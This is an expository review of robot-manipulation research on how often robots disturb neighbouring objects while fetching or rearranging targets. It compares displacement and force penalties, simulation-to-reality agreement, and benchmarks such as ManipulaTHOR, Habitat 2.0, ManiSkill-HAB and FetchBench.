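Wada and colleagues trained a neural network to choose how the robot moves once it has gripped the target. The robot first scans the pile with a camera on its wrist, estimates the position of each object it recognises, and grips the target with a suction cup. The network then scores 729 possible small movements, each a combination of 5 cm steps and 22.5-degree turns, and the robot makes the highest-scoring one and repeats the process. In training, the penalty was the total movement of all the non-target objects, so the network was penalised more for a fall that set off other falls than for a single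 slide.

In simulated tests on 600 new piles, the system moved other objects about 11% less than a conventional planner did, and about 20% less than lifting the target straight up did. The conventional planner looks for a collision-free path and has no good fallback when none exists.

In the real-robot tests, Wada and colleagues compared height maps, which record the surface height at each point of the pile. The robot scanned the pile before and after each attempt. The software excluded the target's region, then computed the share of the area where the height changed by more than 1 cm and the total volume of the change.

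Suppose a box 10 cm wide and 15 cm tall slides 2 cm sideways. It uncovers 20 square centimetres on one side and covers another 20 on the other, so the changed area is 40 square centimetres and the changed volume is 0.6 litres. A taller box would give the same area but a larger volume. A longer slide would increase both, but only until the box had completely left its original place. A plate 8 mm thick could slide across an empty table without adding to the changed area, because the height never changes by 1 cm. Height maps also don't capture anything hidden under other objects. However, they work without identifying any objects, which is a great advantage in a messy pile.

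Wada and colleagues compared two versions of their network on a real arm, using the same 20 piles. The version given only a height map changed 7.1% of the area and 3.2 litres of volume. The version also given estimated object positions changed 4.4% and 2.1 litres. The second version reduced disturbance by more than a third on the real piles and by about 8% in simulation, but the simulated and real measures are different quantities, so only the direction of the difference is comparable. The real test left out the conventional planner and the straight lift, so only simulation supports the claim that learned movements disturb less than those simple alternatives.

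### Taking one object off a shelf

*FetchBot* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem on crowded shelves, where the robot must reach in from the front with little room to manoeuvre. The software first generated a million simulated shelves. It represented objects as groups of small cubes and checked whether any cubes overlapped, which is much faster than running a physics simulation for every arrangement. Generating them all took 12 hours on a machine with eight graphics cards.

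Liu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a first policy to fetch objects with little disturbance, giving it exact information from the simulator. A real robot lacks this information, so they trained a second policy to imitate the first from two camera views. An existing neural network converts the colour images into distance estimates, which differ much less between simulation and reality than colours and textures do. The second policy also learned to predict which parts of the space around the gripper were occupied.

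Liu and colleagues applied a 3 cm displacement limit in simulation, but they found displacement too hard to measure accurately on the real robot, so they could not apply the same precise check to the real successes. They ran ten real trials at each of three levels of difficulty. The last column gives Wilson intervals for the real success rates.

| Shelf | Simulated success | Real success | 95% interval for the real rate |
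|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 96% | 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| Medium | 86% | 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| Hard | 62% | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |

The simulated and real rates match closely, and both fall as the shelves become harder. However, the intervals are wide enough that a simulated rate of 50% or 90% on the medium shelves would also have been consistent with the real result. Some of the hard simulated scenes cannot be solved without a collision, because Liu and colleagues left in arrangements where objects are packed tightly against the target. Even a perfect policy would therefore score below 100% on the hard simulated scenes.

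In the abstract of the conference version, Liu and colleagues later reported a higher figure for the same system, an average success rate of 89.95% in cluttered environments, but didn't say whether those environments were simulated or real. In the abstract of the preprint that Liu posted in August 2025, the same figure is described as a real-world rate. The success rate doesn't measure how far neighbouring objects moved.

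### How well simulated rates predict real ones

Few researchers have compared simulated and real disturbance directly. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares six earlier safety benchmarks for robot manipulation, only two of which include any evaluation on a real robot. *ManiGuard* is itself mainly a simulated benchmark, with 200 household tasks, but it also contains the largest hardware comparison discussed here so far.

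Peng and colleagues tested three fine-tuned vision-language-action models in simulation and on a real Franka arm. In one kind of task, the robot had to fetch an object from among crowded tableware, and in the other it had to open a drawer and leave the path to it clear. The safety rules forbade toppling or dropping any object, including the target. The team ran each kind of task in its original form and with a change to the target's appearance or the objects' location, which gave four settings. Each model made 30 attempts per setting in simulation and another 30 on the real arm, for a total of 360 real attempts.

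They then computed the Pearson correlation between the simulated and real rates across the twelve combinations, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none. The correlation was 0.91 for task success, 0.88 for success without a violation, and 0.09 for the violation rate. A model that often succeeded in simulation also tended to succeed on the real arm, but its simulated violation rate did not predict its real one.

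Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer but not how unsafe it is. The first claim is stronger than the evidence supports. It is based on the rate of success without a violation, which gave the same ranking of the three models in all four settings. But that rate depends heavily on how often the models succeed at all. In the main simulated tests, between 6% and 21% of each fine-tuned model's successes involved a violation, so the rate of success without a violation was never far below the overall success rate. A correlation of 0.88 could therefore come almost entirely from the models' ability to do the task. When Peng and colleagues ranked the models by violation rate instead, only two of the six orderings from simulation held on the real arm.

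The correlation of 0.09 comes from only twelve combinations. Its approximate 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship between simulated and real violations remains possible. Rates measured over thirty attempts are also noisy. Three violations in 30, for example, are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 26%. The simulated rates varied little, too. Comparing the three models with each other in each of the four settings gives twelve pairs, and the simulated rates differed in only six. In the main simulated tests, no model broke the rules on the crowded tableware task, so those results can't predict a difference between models on the real arm.

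The scoring also differed between the two settings. A program checked the rules at every step in simulation, while an operator judged the real attempts by eye, so some of the disagreement may come from the judging rather than the robot's behaviour. But the kinds of mistake were similar. For example, the GR00T model sometimes knocked an object over before opening the drawer, both in simulation and on the real arm.

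Similar overall percentages in simulation and on hardware are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. SmolVLA violated a safety rule in about 16% of its successes on the simulated LIBERO tasks, according to Fan and colleagues' figures, and in 15% of its successes in their hardware pilot. But the simulated figure covers up to eight kinds of violation and the hardware figure covers two, and the objects, thresholds and training data also differ, so the two figures could easily have been far apart without either being wrong.

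A better comparison would start from the same arrangement of objects in both settings, but Peng and colleagues matched their scenes only approximately. Khargonkar and colleagues matched theirs more closely by laying a half-transparent image of the simulated scene over the live camera image and having a person move each real object until the two lined up. They reproduced 20 scenes of five objects and ran 100 trials with each grasping method. They recorded whether the robot grasped and delivered its target, and classified failures as errors of perception, planning or execution. Overlaying the image again after each trial would also show which other objects had moved.

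## What did reinforcement learning agents disturb, and did a penalty stop it?

The original ManipulaTHOR agent disturbed something in roughly half of its successful attempts. Ni and colleagues built an agent that succeeded more often, but it disturbed something in a slightly higher share of its successes. They then added a penalty for disturbance to the reward. When the agent had already learned the task without the penalty, adding it lowered this share from 57% to 42% and only slightly reduced the number of successes. Most agents trained with the penalty from the start never learned to deliver the object.

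### Fetching an object in a simulated kitchen

In Ehsani and colleagues' task, a robot has 200 steps to drive to an object, pick it up with a magnet on its arm, carry it to a given point elsewhere in the room and release it. In Ni and colleagues' version, at each step the agent receives the position of whatever it must reach next and a depth image, which gives the distance to every visible surface. It has no map, so it must work out where the toaster is from successive depth images.

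Ni and colleagues trained agents in 19 of the task's 29 simulated kitchens, used another five (the validation kitchens) to choose between designs, and tested the agents in the last five. The agents trained on six kinds of object, such as apples and mugs. The main test results are for six other kinds, including eggs, pans and spatulas.

The original design succeeded in 61.7% of these test episodes and succeeded without disturbance in 29.8%, so about 52% of its successes involved disturbance (1 − 29.8/61.7). This percentage and the similar ones below are calculated from the published rates. Ehsani and colleagues had originally reported 62.1% and 32.7%, which gives 47%. Ni and colleagues attribute their slightly lower rates to smaller training batches and a newer simulator version with more accurate physics.

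They then improved the agent without changing the reward. They gave it a larger image-processing network and a record of its previous action. They also gave it the goal's position as a distance and two angles, because the original coordinates had no sign, so a mug two metres to the left produced the same numbers as a mug two metres to the right. With these changes and longer training, success rose to 82.7% and success without disturbance to 35.5%, so about 57% of successes involved a disturbance. The overall success rate rose by 21 percentage points, but the rate of success without disturbance rose by only about 6.

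Better agents did not always disturb more. In the validation kitchens, the original design had a success rate of 55.8% and a clean success rate of 12.3%, while the improved one had 73.6% and 18.1%. The share of successes that disturbed something therefore fell from 78% to 75%. The choice of kitchens made a much larger difference than the choice of agent, and five kitchens are a small sample, so the figure of "about half" should be treated as specific to the test kitchens.

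Unfamiliar target objects don't explain the disturbance either. The *Appendices for Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* report the same tests with kinds of object the agents had trained on. The improved agent succeeded in 84.1% of those episodes and succeeded without disturbing other objects in 35.8%. It therefore disturbed other objects in 57% of its successes, the same share as with unfamiliar targets.

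### Charging for displacement

Ni and colleagues' penalty uses the summed displacement from their evaluation. Let d_t be the total distance, at step t, of all objects except the target from their starting places. The new reward is

r′_t = r_t + λ(d_{t−1} − d_t)

where r_t is the original reward and λ sets the size of the penalty. They chose λ = 15, or 15 points per metre, after trying several values in the validation kitchens. If the robot pushes a bowl 20 cm during one step, d rises by 0.2 and the agent loses 3 points. If the bowl then stays where it is, d stops changing and the agent loses nothing more.

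Adding up the charges over an episode of T steps gives

Σ λ(d_{t−1} − d_t) = λ(d_0 − d_T) = −λ d_T

Every intermediate distance is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. The starting distance d_0 is zero, so only the final displacement remains. An agent that pushes the bowl 20 cm and later pushes it all the way back loses 3 points and then regains them.

The refund cancels the penalty exactly only without discounting. With the discount of 0.99 per step, the refund is worth less because it comes later. If the robot moves the bowl at step 30, the 3-point penalty counts as about 2.2 points. If it returns the bowl at step 50, it gets back about 1.8. The temporary move loses the robot 0.4 points, still far less than it would lose by leaving the bowl out of place. Trained agents made such moves in about 5% of test episodes.

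The penalty deters falls much more than small pushes. If a coffee maker falls 90 cm from a counter to the floor, the agent loses at least 13.5 points before discounting, more than the 10 points it earns for completing the task. For a 2 cm nudge, it loses 0.3 points. In the first section's example, a twenty-step detour round a toaster reduced the discounted reward by about 0.8 points. Under the new reward, pushing the toaster 11 cm at step 70 reduces it by about the same amount. An agent that maximises this reward would take the detour to avoid a longer push, but would still push the toaster 5 cm, which the evaluation counts as a disturbance because its limit is about 1 cm.

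### Why the penalty failed from the start

Ni and colleagues first trained new agents on the penalised reward. They did 20 training runs, five for each of four versions of the agent. In 16 of the 20, the final agent succeeded in fewer than 10% of episodes.

The failed agents picked up the target in 94.1% of episodes, but then ended the episode within about seven steps, although they had up to 200. They had learned to use the action that declares the task finished as soon as they had collected the 5 points for the pick-up. This gave up the 10 points for delivery but avoided any penalty for hitting objects on the way.

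This makes sense for an agent that is still clumsy. Suppose it has just learned to pick things up, and that carrying on earns it 2 points on average, from progress towards the destination and an occasional success. If it also displaces other objects by a total of 20 cm, it loses 3 points, so stopping is better by 1 point. Once it always stops, it gets no more practice at carrying, so it never becomes skilled enough to gain more points than it loses. Researchers call this a local optimum, because every small change in behaviour lowers the reward, although a very different behaviour would earn much more.

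Each row of the table shows test results for the main version of the agent, averaged over five training runs. A frame is one step of simulated experience.

| Training | Success | Success without disturbance | Disturbed share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, no penalty, 20 million frames | 61.7% | 29.8% | 52% |
| Improved design, no penalty, 20 million frames | 73.3% | 31.7% | 57% |
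| Improved design, no penalty, 45 million frames | 82.7% | 35.5% | 57% |
| Penalty from the start, 45 million frames | 18.0% | 10.5% | 42% |
| No penalty for 20 million frames, then penalty for 25 million | 80.1% | 46.5% | 42% |

The last two rows have the same disturbed share, but the two methods did not work equally well. The agents with the penalty from the start delivered the object in only 18.0% of episodes on average, and that average depends on a few runs that did learn the task. The middle three runs averaged 4.8%.

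Gu, Chaplot and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement*, cite the drop in performance as evidence that training one policy for a whole task is fragile, since a small change to the reward can ruin it. They prefer to train separate skills and chain them. The failed runs support their point about fragility, but the same experiments include a simple fix that keeps the single policy.

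### Learning the task first

The remedy was to add the penalty later. Ni and colleagues trained the agent on the original reward for 20 million frames, until it could do the task, though it still knocked things about, and then on the penalised reward for another 25 million. By the second stage, the agent was already regularly earning the 10 points for delivery. Stopping early would have meant losing them, so delivering the object more carefully was the better option.

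Adding the penalty only in a second stage of training lowered success from 82.7% to 80.1% and raised success without disturbance from 35.5% to 46.5%, compared with training for the same 45 million frames without a penalty. Results also varied much less between training runs than when the penalty applied from the start. In the validation kitchens, adding the second stage to a closely related version of the agent lowered the disturbed share from 77% to 62%, a drop of about 15 percentage points, as in the test kitchens. The two agents in that comparison may not have trained for equally long, but longer training without a penalty had made no difference to the disturbed share in the test kitchens. The evidence that the penalty helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that improved agents disturb more.

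Still, with the penalty, about 34 of every 100 test episodes ended in a success that disturbed something. The original agent had about 32 such episodes per 100, because it succeeded less often, though a larger share of its successes disturbed something.

When the best penalised agents succeeded, they nearly always disturbed at most two objects and kept the total displacement under 1 metre. They did better than the unpenalised agents at every displacement limit below 2.5 metres, so the improvement doesn't depend on the strict 1 cm test. But a glass moved less than a metre can still fall off a counter, and the penalty gave no extra weight to breakable objects.

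Part of the problem was that the original robot couldn't tilt its camera, so its arm could push objects it couldn't see. Ni and colleagues added camera and wrist rotations, which brought the number of actions to 21. The trained agents almost always looked down as their first action, and they often rotated the wrist while putting the object down. In the validation kitchens, the extra actions raised the penalised agents' success rate from 74.2% to 78.5% of episodes, and their rate of success without disturbing other objects from 26.2% to 29.7%. The share of successful episodes with a disturbance barely changed, from 65% to 62%, so the extra actions mainly helped the agents complete the task.

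The team also trained some agents to predict whether an action would disturb anything, defined as adding at least 1 mm to the total displacement, using correct answers from the simulator. Without a penalty, the prediction task raised clean successes only from 35.5% to 37.2% after 45 million frames, since the agents had no reason to act on the prediction. With the penalty from the start, agents trained on the prediction task did worst of the four versions, with a success rate of 1.4%. Perhaps an agent that can predict disturbance learns even sooner that stopping avoids it, but the experiments didn't test this. In the two-stage training, the prediction task made almost no difference.

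### A constraint instead of a fixed penalty

A designer who uses a fixed penalty has to guess the right size. Constrained reinforcement learning instead sets a limit on the unwanted behaviour and lets the training algorithm adjust the penalty. Ni and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian, a common method of this kind. PPO is the algorithm that trained all their agents, and the Lagrangian part changes the penalty weight as training proceeds:

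new λ = max(0, old λ + η·J)

Here J is the average discounted displacement per episode and η is a small step size. The constraint was that J should not exceed zero.

The method did badly. With a starting weight of 1, agents succeeded in 30.8% of episodes and did so cleanly in 15.2%. With a starting weight of 15, they never succeeded.

The likely reason is that the weight can rise but never fall. In the formula, J can't be negative, because an object can't be less than zero metres from its starting place and, with discounting, a refund is always worth less than the earlier charge. The weight keeps rising until the agent disturbs nothing, and the easiest way for the agent to do that is to stop. A weight that starts at 15 is also at least as harsh throughout training as the fixed penalty that had already failed.

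Ni and colleagues conclude that their two-stage method is much better than PPO-Lagrangian, and in this test it was. But the PPO-Lagrangian agents had no penalty-free first stage, and their constraint allowed no disturbance on average. A fairer comparison would start with an agent that can already do the task and allow some displacement, so that the penalty weight could fall again once the agent stayed within the limit. The results show the value of learning the task first more clearly than they show a weakness of constraints.

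### Charging for force in Habitat 2.0

Other researchers penalised contact force instead of displacement. Szot, Clegg and colleagues (2021), in *Habitat 2.0*, introduced a fast household simulator and trained a wheeled robot with one arm to pick objects from cluttered counters, tables and fridges. The reward included 20 points for success, 5 for picking up the target, and a charge at each step that depended on the collision force C in newtons. The paper prints the charge as

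max(0.001·C, 1)

As written, the penalty subtracts at least 1 point at every step, even when the robot touches nothing. The team probably meant to use the smaller of the two values, which would cap the penalty at 1 point per step. On that reading, a force of 100 newtons would subtract 0.1 points.

There was also a hard limit on the total collision force over an episode. A picking attempt failed and lost another 10 points once the total passed 5,000 newtons. The limit for placing an object was 7,500 newtons. Pressing on a shelf with 50 newtons for 100 steps would reach the picking limit.

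A force penalty discourages different behaviour from a displacement penalty. Pushing an empty cup off a table takes so little force that the force penalty is almost zero, while Ni and colleagues' displacement penalty would be large because the cup falls. A hard blow to a fixed shelf incurs a large force penalty but no displacement penalty, because the shelf doesn't move. A robot that moves a bowl aside and puts it back incurs the force penalty both times, so returning the bowl doesn't cancel the first penalty.

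Szot and colleagues varied the limit when training agents on a single counter with five objects. Very low limits produced cautious agents that avoided hard collisions and succeeded more often, the opposite of what happened in ManipulaTHOR. Several differences could explain the contrast. The robot only had to pick up an object and draw its arm back, so there was little to hit after the pick-up, and it had no action for ending the episode early. The penalty for light contact was also small compared with the reward for success.

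The force limit still allowed contact with the clutter, as agents without cameras showed. They knew where the target and their own arm were but couldn't see the other objects, yet they picked up the target in 78% of episodes with new arrangements of clutter. Szot and colleagues found that these agents moved the arm slowly and felt their way to the target, which kept the forces low. They exceeded the force limit twice as often as agents with cameras and picked up the wrong object three times as often. They probably moved some of the clutter, but the experiment recorded force, not displacement, so it can't show how much.

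For the longer household chores, such as tidying a house, Szot and colleagues removed the force limit during evaluation to make the tests easier. A chore counted as a success if every target object ended up within 15 cm of its goal, no matter how hard the robot had hit other things.

### Force limits in ManiSkill-HAB

In *ManiSkill-HAB*, Shukla, Tao and Su (2024) rebuilt these chores in a faster simulator and made them more realistic. In Habitat 2.0, an object within 15 cm of the gripper snapped into it, but now the robot has to grasp the object, which involves more contact. They kept the limits of 5,000 and 7,500 newtons and added one of 10,000 for opening and closing doors and drawers.

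The same limit may be stricter in Habitat 2.0 than in ManiSkill-HAB, because the Habitat 2.0 robot acts 30 times a second and ManiSkill-HAB's standard rate is 20. If each simulator adds one force reading per action, a steady 50-newton press adds up to 5,000 newtons in 3.3 seconds in Habitat 2.0 and 5 seconds in ManiSkill-HAB.

Excessive force remained a common cause of failure. Shukla and colleagues sorted about 1,000 episodes for each skill and target by what went wrong. With a separate policy for each kind of object, 12% of picking attempts failed because of excessive force in the house-tidying chore, and 20% in the grocery chore, where the robot often reaches into a crowded fridge. With a single policy for all objects, the figures were 20% and 34%. The cracker box was especially difficult because the gripper only fits round its shortest side. In the grocery chore, 61% of the single policy's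 attempts to pick it up failed because of excessive force, compared with 25% of the specialised policy's. Poor grasping and heavy contact seem to go together, but it is impossible to tell from a force total whether the robot hit the box, its neighbours or the shelf.

The limit also allowed a lot of contact in successful episodes. When Shukla and colleagues rescored the finished picking and placing policies with a stricter limit of 1,400 newtons, which they took from research on industrial safety, success fell by 5% to 20%, depending on the skill. In Habitat 2.0, the agents had trained under stricter limits and could adapt to them, which may be why their success didn't fall.

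Some of the contact came after the task was done. Shukla and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if it met the conditions at any point in its 200 steps. In the training apartments, the robot closed the fridge successfully in 87% of episodes, but in 62% of all episodes it then went on to exceed the force limit. Only 25% of episodes still met the conditions at the end. In the full chores, the software moves on to the next skill as soon as one succeeds, so much of this later contact might not occur there.

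The limits on collisions were not the main reason the robots failed at long chores. Shukla and colleagues removed all the limits and also counted a placement as correct if the object was anywhere on the right surface. More attempts succeeded, but no chore had a completion rate above 20%. Because they made both changes together, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the limits.

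In a long chore, disturbance can also directly reduce the success rate, because an object the robot disturbs now may be its next target. Gu and colleagues point out that house-tidying favours careful movement, since the robot can knock a later target out of reach while moving an earlier one. Shukla and colleagues saw a large drop in completion when the robot had to take a second object from the fridge. They inferred from the drop that the first removal had disturbed the other contents too much, but didn't measure how far the objects had moved. Their picking policies had also trained on one removal at a time, so that training didn't reward leaving the next object within reach.

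## When does a robot have to move other objects to do its task?

A robot sometimes has to move other objects to do its task, so a penalty on displacement can penalize moves it couldn't avoid. A two-finger gripper has to fit a finger on each side of an object, so it can't grasp a book in the middle of a tightly packed row until there is room for the fingers. A target may be buried under other objects, which the robot has to move first. It may also be wider than the gripper can open, so the robot has to slide or tip it until a narrower side faces the fingers, which can shift the objects around it.

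A bystander object that the robot pushes on purpose still counts as disturbed. Whether the push was a mistake depends on whether the robot could have done the task with less disturbance and on what happened to the object.

### Learning to push in order to grasp

Two systems from 2018, well before current vision-language-action models, learned to push objects without being told when to push. Zeng, Song and colleagues trained an arm to clear toy blocks from a table (*Learning Synergies between Pushing and Grasping with Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). Software turned each camera image into a height map of a square about 45 cm across. One neural network scored a 10 cm push from every point of the map in 16 directions, and another scored a grasp at every point in 16 orientations. The robot carried out the highest-scoring of these 1.6 million actions, took a new image and repeated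 the process.

A successful grasp earned 1 point. A push earned 0.5 points if it changed the height map by more than a set amount, whether or not it made a grasp easier. Wada and colleagues later used similar before-and-after height maps to measure disturbance, so their tests counted the kind of change rewarded in 2018 against the robot.

Zeng and colleagues rewarded the robot for disturbing objects, but rewarded it more for grasping them. They halved the value of future rewards with each action, so pushing blocks around forever would be worth 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, or 1 point in total, while an unbroken run of successful grasps would approach 2 points.

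A simpler version of the system predicted only the immediate result of an action, which was whether a grasp would succeed or a push would change anything. In simulated piles of 30 blocks, its completion rate was 54.5%, compared with 90.9% for a robot that could only grasp and 100% for the full system. Zeng and colleagues think the simpler version probably kept pushing blocks around until the blocks left the workspace, but they didn't count how many it lost this way.

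Pushing helped most when blocks lay tightly side by side. In 11 difficult simulated arrangements, grasping alone had a completion rate of 40.6% and failed completely on five of them. The full system, which could also push, reached 82.7%. On a real arm with seven difficult arrangements, pushing raised completion from 42.9% to 71.4%. The published averages imply that pushes made up about 22% of the full system's actions in the difficult simulated arrangements and 10% in the random piles, so it pushed more where pushing was more useful. Without the reward for pushing, the system learned more slowly but still reached a grasp success rate of 70% to 80%, only slightly below the full version.

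In *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018), seven robot arms made over 580,000 attempts to grasp objects from bins, with no reward for pushing. An attempt earned 1 point if the gripper held any object above a certain height at the end, and each step before that subtracted 0.05. Two extra steps spent pushing therefore lose 0.1 points, which is worthwhile, ignoring discounting, if they raise the chance of a successful grasp by more than 10 percentage points.

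The resulting policy separated the blocks of a puzzle before picking one up, and it knocked over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to grasp. It succeeded in 96% of attempts on unfamiliar objects. An earlier system that considered only the next grasp succeeded in 78%, but it also couldn't control when the gripper opened and closed, so pushing objects may not explain the difference.

Neither team's main results include a measure of how far the objects scattered. Zeng and colleagues' robot had to remove every object, and Kalashnikov and colleagues' robot could pick up any of them. With no bystander objects to protect, the teams had little reason to measure scatter. Knocking over the ketchup bottle, which was itself the target, did no harm in a bin, but knocking over an open bottle on a dinner table would make a mess. These experiments show that pushing can make grasping easier, but not how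 much pushing would disturb objects that should stay put.

### Ending the episode when an obstacle moves

A designer who wants some objects to stay put can penalize the robot for moving them. In *Rearrangement with Nonprehensile Manipulation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Yuan, Stork and colleagues trained a simulated robot to push a blue cube around red cubes to a green target area. ("Nonprehensile" means without grasping.) The policy took a single camera image as input and chose among five directions, moving the tool 1 cm at a time. An episode ended with a reward of +1 if the blue cube reached the target, or −1 if any red cube moved beyond a set limit.

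The 1-point penalty is only a small part of what the robot loses in a collision. The robot also earns 0.2 points for each centimetre it brings the blue cube closer to the target. If it hits an obstacle with 15 cm to go, it receives the penalty and misses out on 3 points for further progress and 1 point for success, a total loss of 5 points before discounting.

Ni and colleagues' agents, by contrast, often learned to end the episode early to avoid a penalty. Yuan and colleagues' robot could not declare the task finished, and it earned points for steady progress, so stopping early would have meant fewer points. This probably helps explain why Yuan and colleagues' agents could train with a strict rule from the start.

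Random exploration near obstacles still ended many episodes before the robot could learn much. Yuan and colleagues therefore made exploratory moves towards obstacles less likely and balanced the stored training examples between successes and failures. With both changes, successes made up half of the stored examples after about 3,000 episodes, compared with 7,000 without either.

The trained policy succeeded in 85% of random test scenes. Moving a red cube beyond the limit counts as a failure, so the policy kept every red cube within the limit in the successful runs. The success rate doesn't show how many of the failures were collisions. A person who controlled the tool with arrow keys needed slightly fewer moves than the policy, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the policy keeping further away from obstacles.

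One demonstration included a yellow object that wasn't in the policy's training data. The robot completed the task but pushed the yellow object on the way. The policy had learned to avoid the red cubes, but this didn't carry over to the new object.

Yuan and colleagues state that the rule also depends on there being at least one clear path to the target. If obstacles block every path, the robot can't succeed, even if a gentle 3 cm push would open one. They suggest that this explains some of the failures in tests with three or four obstacles.

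### Reducing the reward for success

Zheng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Extrinsic Dexterity in Cluttered Scenes via Dynamics-aware Policy Learning*, let the robot move its neighbours but reduce its reward when it does. "Extrinsic dexterity" means using contact with the surroundings to do what the gripper can't do alone, such as tipping a box over by pressing it against a heavy neighbour. In their task, the robot has to bring a target object to a given position and orientation, within 5 cm and 0.1 radians, without grasping it. The reward for success is

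r = S × (1 − β·D)

where S is 1 if the target reaches its goal and 0 otherwise, D is the displacement of the non-target objects, and β sets how much displacement matters. Small additional rewards encourage the robot to approach the target and move it towards the goal.

The software computes D by representing objects as clouds of points and measuring the distance between nearest points in the clouds before and after, known as the Chamfer distance. Unlike the position-only measures described earlier, this distance changes when a pan turns on the spot, because the points on the handle move.

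This reward makes pushing a trade-off. If we ignore the smaller rewards and discounting, a policy gains from pushing when

p(push) × (1 − β·D) > p(clean)

where the two p values are the chances of success with and without moving the neighbours. Suppose that a clean route works half the time and that pushing raises the chance to 70%. If the push moves the neighbours enough to make β·D equal to 0.2, its expected reward is 0.56, so pushing is better. If β·D is 0.4, the expected reward is 0.42, so the clean route is better. Under Yuan and colleagues' rule, moving an obstacle beyond the limit can never be part of a successful attempt.

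Disturbance reduces the reward only when the robot succeeds. This avoids the problem with Ni and colleagues' penalty, which gave agents that hadn't yet learned the task a reason to avoid trying. However, a failed attempt gets no success reward whether the neighbouring objects stay in place or are scattered across the table.

To choose well, the policy needs to predict what a push will do. Zheng and colleagues first train a separate network, a world model, to predict how every point in the scene will move after a robot action. Its input includes each point's position, velocity and mass. The policy then uses the world model's internal description of the scene. Training alternates between the world model and the policy, so collisions from the policy's imperfect attempts become training data for the world model. Three rounds raised the success rate from 61.3% to 71.8% in scenes with four objects.

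The next table shows the success rate and how far non-target objects moved on average in simulated scenes. CORN is an earlier method whose policy receives information about objects' shapes but not their mass or velocity.

| Method | 4 objects | 8 objects | 12 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping with a collision-free planner | 26.6% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Person controlling the robot | 50.0%, 3.1 cm | 40.0%, 7.5 cm | 20.0%, 21.3 cm |
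| CORN | 46.6%, 3.2 cm | 45.8%, 5.5 cm | 22.2%, 17.4 cm |
| Zheng and colleagues | 71.9%, 2.6 cm | 51.0%, 2.7 cm | 44.6%, 12.7 cm |

Zheng and colleagues' policy succeeded more often than the others and disturbed objects less than CORN or the person at every density. Its average displacement in the most crowded scenes was still more than twelve times the 1 cm total that Ni and colleagues allowed. The displacement figures include failed attempts, so we can't use them to work out what share of successful attempts disturbed other objects.

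The planner's results show how much a ban on contact can reduce success. It succeeded in 34 of 128 scenes with four objects but only 4 of 128 with twelve. Blocked paths did not cause all of these failures, because the planner also had to find a usable grasp. The benchmark was designed for tasks in which contact is necessary, so the effect would probably be smaller in ordinary scenes.

Zheng and colleagues also manually reviewed 50 simulated attempts by each learned policy. Their own policy moved an average of 1.8 neighbours by more than 5 cm per attempt, compared with 4.4 for CORN. It used a neighbour as a support in 42% of attempts, compared with 6% for CORN. In a separate demonstration, they placed a heavy pie and a light can of crisps near the target, and their policy leaned on the pie. When they swapped only the masses, it avoided the pie and leaned on the can.

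Much of the method's advantage over CORN comes from information about mass and velocity. Without either, its success rate with four objects fell to 42.0%, below CORN's 46.6%. Adding velocity raised the success rate to 58.3%, and adding physical properties such as mass raised it to 71.9% and cut displacement from 4.9 to 2.6 cm. The comparison with CORN therefore partly reflects differences in the information the policies receive.

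A real robot has to estimate how heavy objects are. When Zheng and colleagues increased the error in the simulated masses from 0.5% to 50%, the success rate fell only from 66.9% to 62.4%, but the displacement of neighbouring objects almost doubled, from 3.1 to 5.9 cm. The success rate alone would therefore barely show the effect of errors in mass.

On the real arm, a vision-language model estimated each object's mass, which is difficult when a full can looks the same as an empty one. The policy succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts, close to the 26 of 50 for a person controlling the robot. Zheng and colleagues recorded success and time in these trials but not displacement, so the evidence that the policy reduces disturbance comes only from simulation.

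### How much free space a shelf leaves

*FetchBench* (Han, Parakh and colleagues, 2024) tests how often a robot can fetch an object from furniture without moving other objects far. It has 6,000 simulated tasks involving tables, shelves, drawers and baskets. An attempt succeeds if the robot brings the target out into free space and every other object has moved less than 10 cm once the scene has settled. Even with this loose limit, the best method succeeded in only about 20% of tasks. Shelves and baskets were considerably harder than tables and drawers.

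The same pattern appeared with a real arm and a conventional collision-free planner.

| Real scene | Attempts | Success | No path found | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | 52 | 38.5% | 0% | 11.5% |
| Basket on a table | 16 | 18.8% | 18.8% | 6.3% |
| Shelf | 83 | 13.3% | 31.3% | 27.7% |
| Basket on a shelf | 16 | 6.3% | 43.8% | 6.3% |

The planner always found a path on the open tabletop when it had a grasp to aim for, but it found none in almost a third of the shelf attempts. A path may still have existed in those attempts, because a planner can miss a narrow route and a partial camera view can make free space look blocked.

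Han and colleagues ran simulated tests that help separate these explanations. They gave two planners the exact shape of the scene and a set of known good grasps. One planner failed to find a path to the target in about 14% of tasks and the other in only about 5%, so a clear approach existed in most of the tasks where the first failed. The first planner also found a complete route, to the target and back out, in 78% of tasks, so at least that share had a collision-free route for the arm.

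Actual success with this planner was lower, at 67%, mainly because objects slipped from the gripper. Success fell to 19% when the planner had only partial camera data. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from not knowing where the free space is. Some shelves are too tightly packed, as Liu and colleagues found with their hardest simulated scenes for FetchBot, but that usually isn't why a robot hits something on a shelf.

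### Testing whether a violation was avoidable

Fan and colleagues looked for tasks that might force a robot to break their safety rules. For each task in SafeVLA-Bench, they calculated the share of each policy's successes that involved a violation, and then took the lowest value:

SI = minimum over policies of P(violation | success)

If one policy breaks a rule in 60% of its successes and another in 5%, SI is 5%, and the task probably doesn't require the first policy's violations. If even the policy with the lowest rate breaks the rule in 60% of its successes, the task may require breaking it.

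They calculated SI for the 58 tasks on which at least three policies succeeded. It was above zero on 26 tasks, at least 20% on 15 and above 50% on four. The highest value was 100%, for moving an object from a drawer to a counter, where every success by every policy involved a violation.

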